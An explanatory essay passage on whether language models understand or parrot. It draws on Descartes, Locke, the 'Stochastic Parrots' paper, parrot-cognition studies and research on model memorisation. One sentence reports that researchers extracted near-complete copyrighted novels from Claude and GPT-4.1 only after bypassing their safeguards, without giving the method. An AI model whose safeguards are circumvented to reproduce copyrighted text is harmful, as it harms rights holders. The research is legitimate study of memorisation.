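# Does a language model understand what it says, or does it talk like a parrot?

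## The parrot comparison and what it denies

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then produce text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to hold a conversation. People who doubt that these systems understand anything often compare them to parrots, which repeat speech without knowing what it means. Since 2021, the usual phrase for this has been "stochastic parrot". Others answer that a language model composes sentences nobody has written before, and that what it writes depends on whom it is addressing. Philosophers were already using parrots in the seventeenth century to distinguish speaking from making word-like sounds.

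A mother at the front door tells her son, "It's raining, take an umbrella." She has put the sentence together herself. She has seen the rain, and her word "raining" refers to that rain. She knows that her son is going out and hasn't looked out the window, which is why she mentions the weather. She wants him to take the umbrella and expects him to see that she is speaking for that reason.

A parrot that has heard a mother say "It's raining, take an umbrella" every wet morning repeats the sentence. Most people would say that the bird means nothing by it, since it would say the same thing in an empty house during a drought. This is mimicry, which means reproducing forms one has heard or read without using them to convey what they mean. Some trained parrots do much better, but people who make the comparison have the mimic in mind. Now suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to walk to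 the station, a program fetches the local weather report, and the chatbot prints "It's raining, take an umbrella." The sentence fits the occasion, and the chatbot would probably have left out the umbrella if she had said she was driving. Is the chatbot like the mother, or like a parrot with a much larger stock of phrases? The answer may differ for each of the things the mother did in saying her sentence.

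### Descartes and Locke on parrots

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes discussed machines before he turned to parrots. He thought two tests would always expose a machine built to look human and copy human actions as closely as possible. The first was whether it could arrange words in varying ways to reply aptly to whatever anyone said in front of it, which even the dullest human being can do. He could not imagine a machine doing this, though he could easily imagine one uttering words that matched what was happening to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place or crying out that you are hurting it when touched in another. The second test was whether it could act well in as wide a range of situations as a person can. Descartes argued that reason serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and no machine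 could in practice hold enough of them for all the occurrences of life.

Descartes went on to say that the same tests separate people from animals. Magpies and parrots can utter words, so they have the organs for speech. People born deaf and mute lack the use of those organs but invent signs to make their thoughts known. In the English translation, the birds cannot speak "so as to show that they understand what they say". The French original, the *Discours de la méthode*, uses the verb *penser*, so the birds do not show that they *think* what they say. The French wording concerns whether the words express a thought. The parrot in the hall has no opinion about the weather, so its sentence cannot express one.

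Descartes tightened the condition in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which appears in *Descartes on the significance of language*. He counted words as evidence of thought only if they are relevant to the topic. He added this "to exclude the speech of parrots", but deliberately included the speech of the mad, which is relevant even when it doesn't follow reason. He also ruled out anything that expresses a passion, including the tricks that people train animals to do. If a magpie says good-day to its mistress because she has always given it a treat for saying so, the greeting expresses only its hope of eating.

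Millière and Buckner (2026) open their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, with Descartes's claim that no machine could give a relevant answer to whatever is said to it. They observe that language models appear to challenge this claim. Today's chatbots do give relevant answers to nearly anything one types, so by Descartes's test they belong with humans. Either they think, or relevant answers were never good evidence of thought. Anyone who still wants to call a chatbot a parrot has to take the second option, and needs a different reason from the one Descartes gave.

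Locke made a parrot comparison in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He wrote that parrots can learn to make distinct enough sounds but are not capable of language, because a speaker must also use the sounds as signs of ideas in his own mind, to make those ideas known to a hearer. Locke concluded that nobody can make a word the sign of an idea he does not have. A child who has noticed only the colour of gold means only that shining yellow by "gold", and will apply the word to a peacock's tail. Someone who has also noticed the weight of gold, or that it melts, means more by the word.

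On this view, a good answer by itself proves little about understanding, which depends on whether anything inside the speaker corresponds to the words. Locke also observed that people learn many words before they have the ideas that go with them, so "not only children but men" speak several words just as parrots do, out of habit. In Locke's sense, a person can parrot the word "inflation" but understand "umbrella", and there is no obvious reason why a machine would have to parrot all of its words or none.

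### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Given a run of tokens, it computes for every token on the list the probability that this one comes next:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

After "It's raining, take an", a good model gives "umbrella" a high probability and "elephant" a tiny one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that set how strongly each unit in the network affects others. To train the network, a program feeds it real text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.8 for "umbrella" gives an error of about 0.22,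 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training pushes the weights towards whatever improves the predictions, and nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about rain into the network.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its main mechanism, attention, updates the network's internal record of each token with information from the other tokens in the text. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". Each layer of the network repeats this update, so by the last layer the record of a word reflects much of its context.

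Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. The resulting network can continue any text plausibly but is not much use in conversation. Given "I'm about to walk to the station", it may just continue the story. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on example conversations, then on people's rankings of alternative replies to make the preferred sort of reply more likely, and often on tasks with checkable answers as well. The finished chatbot still writes one token at a time, so the umbrella sentence takes about eight rounds. In each round, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, a program picks one (usually by a weighted random draw, which is one reason for the word "stochastic"),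 and the lengthened text goes back into the network.

Researchers can also look at what happens inside the network between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect information in the model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Steering means changing that activity to see how the output changes. It can give stronger evidence than a probe, because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that tested whether a model used information about grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about number from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been relying on that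 information. Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a weather report is about the weather. It has no special connection with intending to do things. Philosophers also use the term communicative intention, which is the aim of getting a listener to think or do something by letting the listener recognise that aim. The mother at the door had one. If she had silently hung the umbrella on her son's arm, she would have wanted the same result without relying on him to recognise her aim.

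### The 2021 passage

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper concerns the harms of building ever larger language models: the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the internet, and the difficulty of documenting so much data. The passage on parrots takes up about a page. In the paper, "language model" means any system trained to predict strings of text. Its examples include GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Switch-C, the largest, with about 1.6 trillion. At the time, GPT-3 had only been pretrained.

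Their best-known sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". A few lines earlier they list what the text does not rest on. Taken apart, the passage contains four claims, which come to this in the umbrella case:

1. The model assembles its text from forms in its training data. It prints "take an umbrella" because those words tend to go together and to follow talk of rain.
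2. The text rests on no communicative intent. Nothing in the model is trying to get the user to take an umbrella.
3. The text rests on no model of the world. The model has no information about rain as such, how it falls or what it does to people, only about the word.
4. The text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind. The model does not register that this user is going out on foot and hasn't heard the forecast.

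These claims are largely independent. A system could have detailed information about the world and its reader but no aim of its own in writing. It could also produce entirely new sentences without any information about who was reading them.

Bender and colleagues give one reason for all three denials. The text "can't have been" grounded in any of these things, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine has no ability to do that. This reason rests on the paper's earlier argument that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued this at length the year before, using a thought experiment about an octopus. The 2021 paper adds evidence from experiments in which models that had done well on tests of language understanding did badly once researchers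 removed accidental cues from the questions. The experiments showed that those models had passed the tests for the wrong reasons, but could not show that every later model would do the same.

The paper's explanation of why readers find so much meaning in text that, on its account, has none is probably the strongest part of the passage. When people talk, they rely on common ground, which is what they take to be shared between them, and they keep track of what the other person believes and wants. They do this with absent authors too. A reader who knows nothing about the writer of a leaflet still forms a partial idea of who wrote it and why, and uses that idea to interpret the words. Readers do the same with fluent text from a machine, so the intention they seem to find is one they have supplied. The paper's example is a set of questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary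 company. Other researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of the exchange, and it continued in the same format with a long, orderly biography of the group's leader, which reads as though an informed person had written it for someone who had asked.

The habit can do damage. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The man did mean something by his post, but people who could not read the original took the machine's wording as his meaning.

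But we can't tell from this whether a given text has an intention behind it. People would read a chatbot's reply as the work of someone with a purpose even if no such person existed. So a reader's impression of being understood is very weak evidence that the chatbot understands, and better evidence will have to come from somewhere else.

### What two of the authors wrote in 2026

Both Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, after it had spread far beyond the paper. Bender wrote in a May post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, that the phrase is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. She also said that it draws on the English verb "to parrot" and not on the bird, so discoveries about parrots' intelligence don't count against it.

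In ordinary English, to parrot something is to repeat it without understanding. Someone who says a language model parrots text has therefore already assumed that it doesn't understand the text. To find out whether the description is accurate, a reader still has to examine what the model does.

Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models and not to the larger AI systems built around them. In her account, a model learns statistics about which pieces of text follow which, and then parrots short spans according to how probable they are as continuations. She does not mean that it plays back its training text verbatim. She says the phrase was meant to expose a bad inference, in which people associate fluency with intelligence and so conclude that models that write fluently are intelligent. She is right that this is an error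 in logic, but the error does not show that the models are not intelligent, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Her restriction is harder to apply than it looks. The weather lookup in the umbrella example clearly belongs to the larger system, but post-training changes the weights of the language model itself, and the network with those changed weights is what answers the user. One has to examine that network to find out whether the 2021 description still fits it.

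### Checking the denials

The parrot metaphor may be impossible to refute. The 2021 sentences are easier to challenge, because each makes a claim about what does or doesn't lie behind the text. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) examines them one at a time in an essay largely sympathetic to the paper. He accepts that a model has no intent of its own behind its text. On the claim about the world, he thinks a model's text reflects how people talk and not how things are. He thinks live data changes little, because a timetable that the model checks to see whether a train has left is also text. He finds the denial about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept. He points out that a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader, though he still doesn't believe that the model imagines anybody.

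The authors' reason also has problems, starting with the claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. As Salvaggio notes, much of the internet consists of people doing just that. He answers on the authors' behalf that the data preserve the wording of these exchanges and not the intent behind them. That seems right, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. What people write depends heavily on whom they are writing to. A network that has to predict the next word of a letter would do better with some information about its recipient, and training favours whatever improves predictions. A listener model is information inside a speaker about the person it is addressing that affects what it says. Such a model could in principle arise from wording alone.

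Post-training weakens the reason further, because there people do react to what the model writes, and their reactions change its weights. Descartes might have thought of the magpie and its titbit, and a model that had learned one rewarded phrase for one occasion would deserve the comparison. But the rankings cover replies to a huge variety of requests, and a reply that suits one person may be useless to another. Bender and colleagues did anticipate part of this. They say in a footnote that guiding a model's output towards certain styles or topics is not the same as giving it communicative intent, and they suggest telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is an odd test for an intention, because a new law could make a company answerable for its chatbot's statements without any change to the model.

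The inference from training to finished model is weaker than "can't have been" suggests. Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting tokens. This reasoning overlooks post-training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system became. Millière and Buckner do allow that training data and training goals plausibly limit what a model can learn. The argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore gives grounds to expect that a model will lack what the paper says it lacks, but establishing this requires checking, and tools exist to check several of the claims. Researchers can search the training text for the sentences a model produces. They can also probe its internal activity for information about the world or the user, then steer that activity to see whether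 the information makes any difference.

Suppose researchers found the part of the chatbot's internal activity that carries the information "this user is going on foot" and changed it to "this user is driving", without changing the text of the conversation, and the reply no longer mentioned the umbrella. Whether this would refute the denial about the reader's state of mind depends on what "grounded in" means. If text is grounded in a model of the reader when information about the reader helps to produce it, the result would be strong evidence against the denial, at least for that piece of information. Bender and colleagues could answer that they meant something stronger, that text is grounded in this way only when somebody uses what they know of the reader to tell the reader something. The denial about the reader would then depend on the denial of communicative intent, and no experiment on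 listener models could settle it alone.

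## What a parrot does when it talks

Real parrots can do more than the verb "to parrot" suggests. Some get a particular bird's attention by copying its call, and a few have learned to answer questions in English.

### How a parrot learns a sound

Few animals can learn new sounds by listening. Biologists know most about how songbirds do it. A young songbird first memorises the song of an adult, often its father. It then sings, listens to itself and adjusts its voice until the result matches the memory. White-crowned sparrows memorise in spring and start to sing in autumn, so biologists can study the two steps separately. According to *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, a sparrow that never hears an adult doesn't develop a proper song, and neither does one that goes deaf between memorising and singing. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory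 phase for imitative vocal learning*, found that young songbirds start to memorise the adult's song only once they have begun to babble, so the order of the steps is less clear-cut than biologists used to think.

The evidence for parrots is thinner, but the review *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* concludes that learning from a stored memory is "most likely also present" in them. Unlike the zebra finch, the songbird that biologists have studied most, parrots of both sexes learn new sounds throughout their lives. Parrots also use their tongues to shape sounds, as people do.

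Some of the best evidence on the separate steps in parrots comes from the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, who began teaching English words to African grey parrots in 1977. *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* (Pepperberg, 2021) describes an experiment in which a trainer handled an object in front of a parrot called Griffin and named it repeatedly. After 50 sessions Griffin had not said the word. Two people then acted out a conversation in front of him in which saying the word got the speaker the object, and he said it after two or three sessions. Birds usually need about 20 sessions of this kind, so Pepperberg infers that Griffin had already stored the word but didn't know how to use it.

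A parrot needs time to learn a word, especially one with sounds it has never made. Pepperberg's best-known parrot, Alex, took nine months to learn "mah-mah", his version of "matter". Learning from people also helps. Pepperberg used live trainers to teach two young parrots, Alo and Kyaaro, two words each, and played them two other words on tape. Both birds learned only the words their trainers taught. Each bird's taped words were the ones the other was taught by trainers, so the result can't be explained by some words being harder.

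In March 2025 the neuroscientists Zetian Yang and Michael Long published a study in *Nature* of how budgerigars, which are small parrots, control their voices. They recorded individual nerve cells in four birds, in a brain region that strongly influences the vocal muscles. According to NYU Langone Health, where Long works, different cells became active at different pitches, like the keys of a piano, and different groups of cells produced sounds resembling consonants and vowels. A budgerigar can combine these "keys" in new ways. In the zebra finch, a songbird, each sound has its own complicated pattern of activity, and the bird needs more than 100,000 practice attempts to learn one rigid song. Erich Jarvis, a neuroscientist who took no part in the study, said in Smithsonian magazine that in this respect parrots are closer to humans than to songbirds.

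The birds in this study were chirping and trilling, not speaking English. The region Yang and Long recorded controls how a sound comes out, so their results help explain why parrots are such flexible mimics. They have yet to study what decides which sounds the bird makes, so the results don't explain why a parrot says one thing rather than another.

### Copying a call to reach one bird

Wild parrots have no people to imitate, but some imitate each other. Orange-fronted conures, small parrots that live in Costa Rica, travel in flocks that keep splitting and merging. Before two flocks join, the birds always exchange contact calls. Each conure has its own recognisable call, but during an exchange it often changes that call almost at once to match another bird's. *Vocal Imitation in Parrots Allows Addressing of Specific Individuals* (Balsby, Momberg and Dabelsteen, 2012) tested whether imitating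 a bird's call singles out that bird.

Researchers caught 36 conures from 27 flocks and kept each one alone in an aviary for a few days to record its call. They then formed 18 pairs of birds from different flocks. For each trial, they searched a library of other conures' calls for one that closely resembled the call of one bird in the pair, and played it ten times at ten-second intervals. Each pair had four trials, two imitating each bird. The researchers discarded 28 of the 72 trials because they couldn't tell which bird was calling or because wild conures outside the aviary had joined in.

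Both birds heard the same playback, but the one whose call it imitated called more and answered sooner. The difference in calling rate came from the males, who called much more when the playback imitated them than when it imitated the other bird, while females called about as much either way.

This is direct evidence only about listeners, because the calls came from a loudspeaker. Balsby and colleagues inferred from the replies that a conure can address another bird by imitating it. The inference is reasonable, because free conures do imitate each other in these exchanges. But the caller may need very little information about the other bird beyond the call it has just heard, which is why Balsby and colleagues think the method suits a flock full of strangers. Parrot species also differ in how they use calls. Male budgerigars imitate the calls of their mates, but *The effect of social structure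 on vocal flexibility in monk parakeets* reports that monk parakeets sound less like their close companions, usually their mates, than expected by chance.

Matching a call for a few moments may also involve a different process from learning a word permanently. Even so, the conures show that an animal can be addressing another when it copies a sound, since a conure addresses a particular bird by copying that bird's call.

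### Parrots that use names

Pet parrots often say the names of people and animals around them. For *Name use by companion parrots*, Benedict, Groiss and colleagues (2026) asked owners to list their birds' phrases and when the birds said them. Of the 884 parrots reported, 413 said at least one name, most often their own. Owners described the circumstances for 170 of these. The researchers judged that 88 birds had used a name for the right person or animal, and that 42 of them had used it for that individual alone. Grey parrots did best. Among the 45 whose owners described the circumstances, 67% used a name for the right individual and 38% used it only for that individual.

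One parrot said "goodnight" and the right name to each of the other birds as they went to bed, whatever the order. At least ten parrots asked for particular people by name only when those people were away. Many others greeted visitors with "Hi" followed by the parrot's *own* name, which is what people say to the parrot. That greeting looks like plain mimicry, though it may still get the parrot the attention it wants.

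Benedict and colleagues acknowledge that owners tend to report the phrases they find meaningful and may read too much into them. For example, an owner will remember a parrot calling the dog by name better than the times it said the name to an empty room. The survey is good evidence that many parrots learn names, but much weaker evidence that they know whose names they are. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to choose the questions in advance and count the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

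### Alex

Pepperberg trained the parrot Alex over many years. Earlier experimenters had given hungry birds food for each correct word, whatever the word meant, so every word became a request for food and the birds learned little speech. Pepperberg adapted a different method, which she calls model/rival training. While the parrot watches, one person holds up an object, such as a key, and asks another person what it is. If the second person says "key", she gets the key. If she answers wrongly or mumbles, the first person scolds her and briefly hides the key. The second person is both a model for the parrot to copy and its rival for the key and the trainer's attention. The two people then swap roles, and the parrot gets turns of its own.

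Giving a parrot the object it has named ties the word closely to the object, but it also makes the word ambiguous, because a parrot that says "key" may be identifying a key or asking for one. Pepperberg therefore taught Alex to say "I want" before a request. About three times in four he wanted what he had asked for, and he usually refused a substitute by saying "no" and repeating the request. He eventually learned labels for more than 100 objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to eight.

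Alex's best-documented test concerned sameness and difference. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) reports trials in which a tester showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to reply "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah" (material). If asked "What's different?" about a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, he had to say "colour", not "green". Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. On first attempts, Alex got 69 of 99 questions right (69.7%) with familiar kinds of object, and 79 of 96 (82.3%) with pairs that included new objects or new combinations of features. Pepperberg suggests that he paid more attention to new objects because he got to keep and chew them.

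Alex could have earned these scores without listening to the question. In the usual trials the two objects shared or differed in exactly one feature, so he could have looked for the odd feature and named it. Pepperberg therefore added trials in which this would give the wrong answer. For example, a tester showed him a yellow and a blue wooden triangle and asked "What's same?" Both "shape" and "mah-mah" were correct, and colour, the odd feature, was the only wrong answer of the three. Alex was right in 49 of 55 such trials (89.1%). Guessing would have given about 67%, and always naming the odd feature would have failed nearly every time.

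### Doubts about Alex

Anyone who tests an animal's intelligence has to avoid giving it accidental cues. The horse Clever Hans seemed to count by tapping its hoof but was reacting to small movements of its trainer's head and body. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that researchers still run studies in which a single person sets up each trial, watches the animal choose and records the choice. Pepperberg divided the work when she tested Alex on sameness and difference. The testers had never trained him on those concepts, and a student who took no part in the testing chose the questions. Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard, without knowing which objects he was looking at. Testers also mixed in other questions, such as "How many?", so that he couldn't settle into one set of answers.

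The tester could still see the objects, so these precautions don't completely rule out cueing. But to cue Alex, a succession of testers would have had to signal which word to say, not just when to stop, which was all Clever Hans needed. It is hard to see how they could have done that by accident.

Critics also objected that Pepperberg was relying on one exceptional bird. In Lafeber's *Replication In The Lab*, she replied that she had chosen Alex at random from a group of eight. Alex wasn't the only bird to learn labels through model/rival training, since Griffin, Alo and Kyaaro did too. The evidence that he wasn't exceptional is weaker for the harder tasks, because her 2021 review credits him with the main results on sameness, relative size and number, and calls him her most successful subject. Another limitation is that all these birds learned in her laboratory.

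The psychologist Herbert Terrace had withdrawn his own claims about a chimpanzee's signing after deciding that the animal was imitating its teacher. He told The New York Times (1999) that Alex was giving "a rote response", and also called it "a complex discriminative performance". The first description doesn't fit, because a rote response is a fixed reply to a fixed cue, and Alex answered correctly about objects he had never handled and changed his answer with the question. The second is harder to dismiss, because Alex may have learned complex rules about which sound earns a reward in which situation, without his words standing for anything.

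In *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* (2021), Pepperberg distinguishes association, as when an animal learns that pressing a red button brings food, from reference, where a word stands for something in any situation. She admits that reference starts from associations and that nobody can say exactly when one becomes the other. Her case that her parrot Alex used words to refer to things is based on how he used them outside the situations in which he learned them. He asked for things that were out of sight, and he asked his trainers what new objects were called. The first time someone showed him two objects of equal size and asked which colour was bigger, he asked "What's same?" and then answered "none", a word he had learned in a task about sameness.

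A single episode like this could be luck. Alex's scores on nearly a hundred new pairs are stronger evidence, and they make it likely that his words tracked colour, shape and material in general. That may not be enough for understanding. Some philosophers would deny that even a parrot that never misapplied "red" understood the word. Pepperberg herself says she knows of no evidence that any animal has used symbols to refer to the future.

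### Repeating, calling and labelling

Alex could also merely mimic. Pepperberg tried to teach him a counting sequence of eight words adapted from Korean, *il ee bam ba oo yuk chil gal*, without connecting the words to quantities. After nine months he could recite the sequence whenever someone said "Say number?", but he never learned to count with it, even after trainers showed him how the words matched sets of objects. He was already using English number words for quantities. Pepperberg blames the training, which had given him no use for the new words.

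So the same parrot can use some words to label things and merely repeat others, much as Locke thought people do. It therefore makes more sense to classify what parrots say than the parrots themselves. A bird is merely repeating when something triggers a phrase that stays the same whoever is listening and whatever is in front of the bird, as with Alex's Korean numbers. It is calling to another individual when its sound depends on which one it is addressing, as a conure's imitation does. It is labelling when its word depends on what it perceives, as "colour" and "shape" did in Alex's tests.

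Calling and labelling can each occur without the other. The conure's call reaches a particular bird without describing anything, and Alex's correct answer was the same whoever asked. A parrot that says "goodnight" to each bird by name may be doing both. The mother at the door went further, mentioning the rain because her son hadn't seen it. Alex's tests couldn't show whether he would tell someone about something they hadn't seen, because the person asking could already see the objects.

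## Whether a language model copies or composes

The parrot Alex answered questions with single words and a few set phrases, while language models write whole pages that nobody has written before. Writing new text rules out simple playback, but it doesn't prove that the models aren't parrots, as people often claim, because even a very crude program can write a new sentence.

### New sentences are cheap

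Suppose a program has read only two sentences, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird". All it keeps is a record of which word follows which. To write, it starts with "the" and keeps picking a next word, in proportion to how often that word followed the current one. "The" occurs four times in the two sentences, followed once by "dog", twice by "cat" and once by "bird", so the program picks "dog" with probability 1/4. "Chased" always follows "dog", and "the" always follows "chased". The program then picks "bird" with probability 1/4 and stops, because "bird" ended its sentence. The probability that it writes "the dog chased the bird" is

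$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{16}$$

The program also prints each of the two original sentences with probability 1/16, so it is as likely to write this new sentence as to repeat either of the old ones. Yet its only information about dogs and birds is which words appear next to "dog" and "bird". Half the time it prints "the cat" or "the bird" and stops. Occasionally it prints something like "the dog chased the dog chased the cat".

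A new sentence therefore shows that a program doesn't only copy sentences, but it is not evidence of understanding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) described a language model as stitching forms together, which the word-pair program does, and never claimed that a model only copies sentences. Showing that a language model does more than stitch forms together requires examining how it produces its sentences.

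### The table of all conversations

A chatbot can't simply look up its replies, because there are far more possible messages than its training text could contain. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, different strings of 20 tokens, while a training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) of them. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but the result holds without them. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and the training text could hold fewer than one in 10<sup>16</sup> of those. The text contains "hello" many times, but it almost certainly doesn't contain the paragraph a user types about her own problem, and a program that could only look up stored exchanges would have no reply to give her.

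Miller's estimate appears in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in a famous thought experiment about a machine that looks up everything it says. Block asks us to imagine that programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would already have thought of anything clever it said, such as a good pun.

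Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. This is a problem for Descartes's test, which requires apt replies to whatever anyone says, because the machine would pass it.

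One objection to Block's machine is that it couldn't exist. Block calculates that an hour's conversation of about 100 sentences would require something like 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and that a counterexample only has to be conceivable to refute a definition. That seems right. But because the machine couldn't exist, it is no model of any real chatbot. A real computer that holds a sensible hour-long conversation must be doing something other than looking up the whole exchange.

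The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that the imaginary machine is obviously stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), he imagines a program that models a human mind in detail. Other software could automatically convert it into a giant table that gives the same answers, without any programmer having thought of the puns. McDermott argues that anyone who grants the original program a mind should grant one to the table too. One could reply that the thinking happened while the software was filling in the table, and the table only stores the results. Either way, we can't tell how clever a table is without knowing where its entries came from.

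Any program without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, whether it looks the answer up or works it out. Yet a common complaint, made by one reader in a comment on the Inference Magazine essay *The Parrot is Dead*, is that a language model is still a lookup table because, without the random draw, each input always leads to the same output. One could write out all the sums of two numbers below 100 as a table with 10,000 entries, and a child who has learned to carry would give the same answers as someone who had memorised it. The table lists the answers without showing how they were produced. When researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found a mix of lookup and calculation. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, another found its last digit by using something like a memorised table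 of one-digit sums, and the network then combined the two results.

### How much models copy

Language models memorise some of their training text. Researchers can measure how much of a model's output is new only if they have access to everything it was trained on, which companies rarely allow. McCoy and colleagues, with a set of tests called RAVEN, and later Merrill and colleagues used models whose training text is open. They cut the models' output into runs of words and counted how many never occur in that text. The share of new runs rises with their length, from almost none at two or three words to nearly all for long runs.

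Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore used runs of four, five and six words. They gave models from two families with open training data, OLMo and Pythia, 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the quality of each answer, and its scores agreed moderately well with people's. For comparison, they applied the same measures to human answers.

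In the poetry task, 70.5% of the five-word sequences written by the post-trained OLMo model were absent from its training text, compared with 35.8% for the human lines. The quality scores were nearly equal (0.62 and 0.63 out of 1). Some of the human lines may themselves have been in the training text, which would make people look less original than they are. In the practical problems, the model's wording was almost as new as the human wording (55.9% against 60.1%), but its solutions were much worse (0.62 against 0.91 for quality). Models that had only been pretrained did worse than people on the combined measure in most comparisons, mainly because their answers were poor.

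Padmakumar and colleagues also varied how randomly the models chose each token. More randomness always made the text more original, but beyond a certain point it also made the text much worse. As with the word-pair program, counting new phrases doesn't separate inventive lines from garbled ones. These studies are therefore good evidence against copying, but weak evidence about what the models do instead.

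Copying is also harder to identify than one might expect. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages that Pythia models reproduced exactly. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 without a mistake. They sorted these passages into three groups:

- Recitation covers passages that occur at least six times in the training text, such as software licences, prayers and the standard wording of web pages. These made up the majority.
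- Reconstruction covers passages that follow an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list. A model that has learned the pattern can produce such a passage perfectly without ever having met it.
- Recollection covers everything else, including passages the model met only once or a few times. These rose from about 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

An exact match with the training text is not always copying. Similarly, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training text. To measure memorization separately from learning general patterns, they trained models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored information about it. The models could store about 3.6 bits per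 weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

When Morris and colleagues used ordinary text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. The models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion weights. If larger models have the same capacity per weight, one with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens could store about one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. Identifying one token from a list of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. Ordinary prose is predictable enough to need fewer bits per token, but still far too many for such a model to store its whole training text. Capacity estimates vary with the method. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites another study that found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared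 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. These lower figures would leave even less room for copies.

Language models memorize more of some books than of others, though. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get four commercial models to reproduce published books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The most they recovered of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

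A model that can recite nearly a whole novel does some parroting, probably because famous books appear many times in the training text, whole or in quotation. But most of what a chatbot writes answers requests that nobody has made in quite those words. As with Alex and his Korean numbers, one has to ask whether each piece of output was recited, because a model that recited a novel in one conversation may not have recited its advice about an umbrella in another.

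### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In the word-pair program, each word depends only on the word before it. Someone writing a rhyming couplet has to work differently, because the second line must make sense and end on the right sound. A poet who didn't think about the rhyme until the last word would often get stuck.

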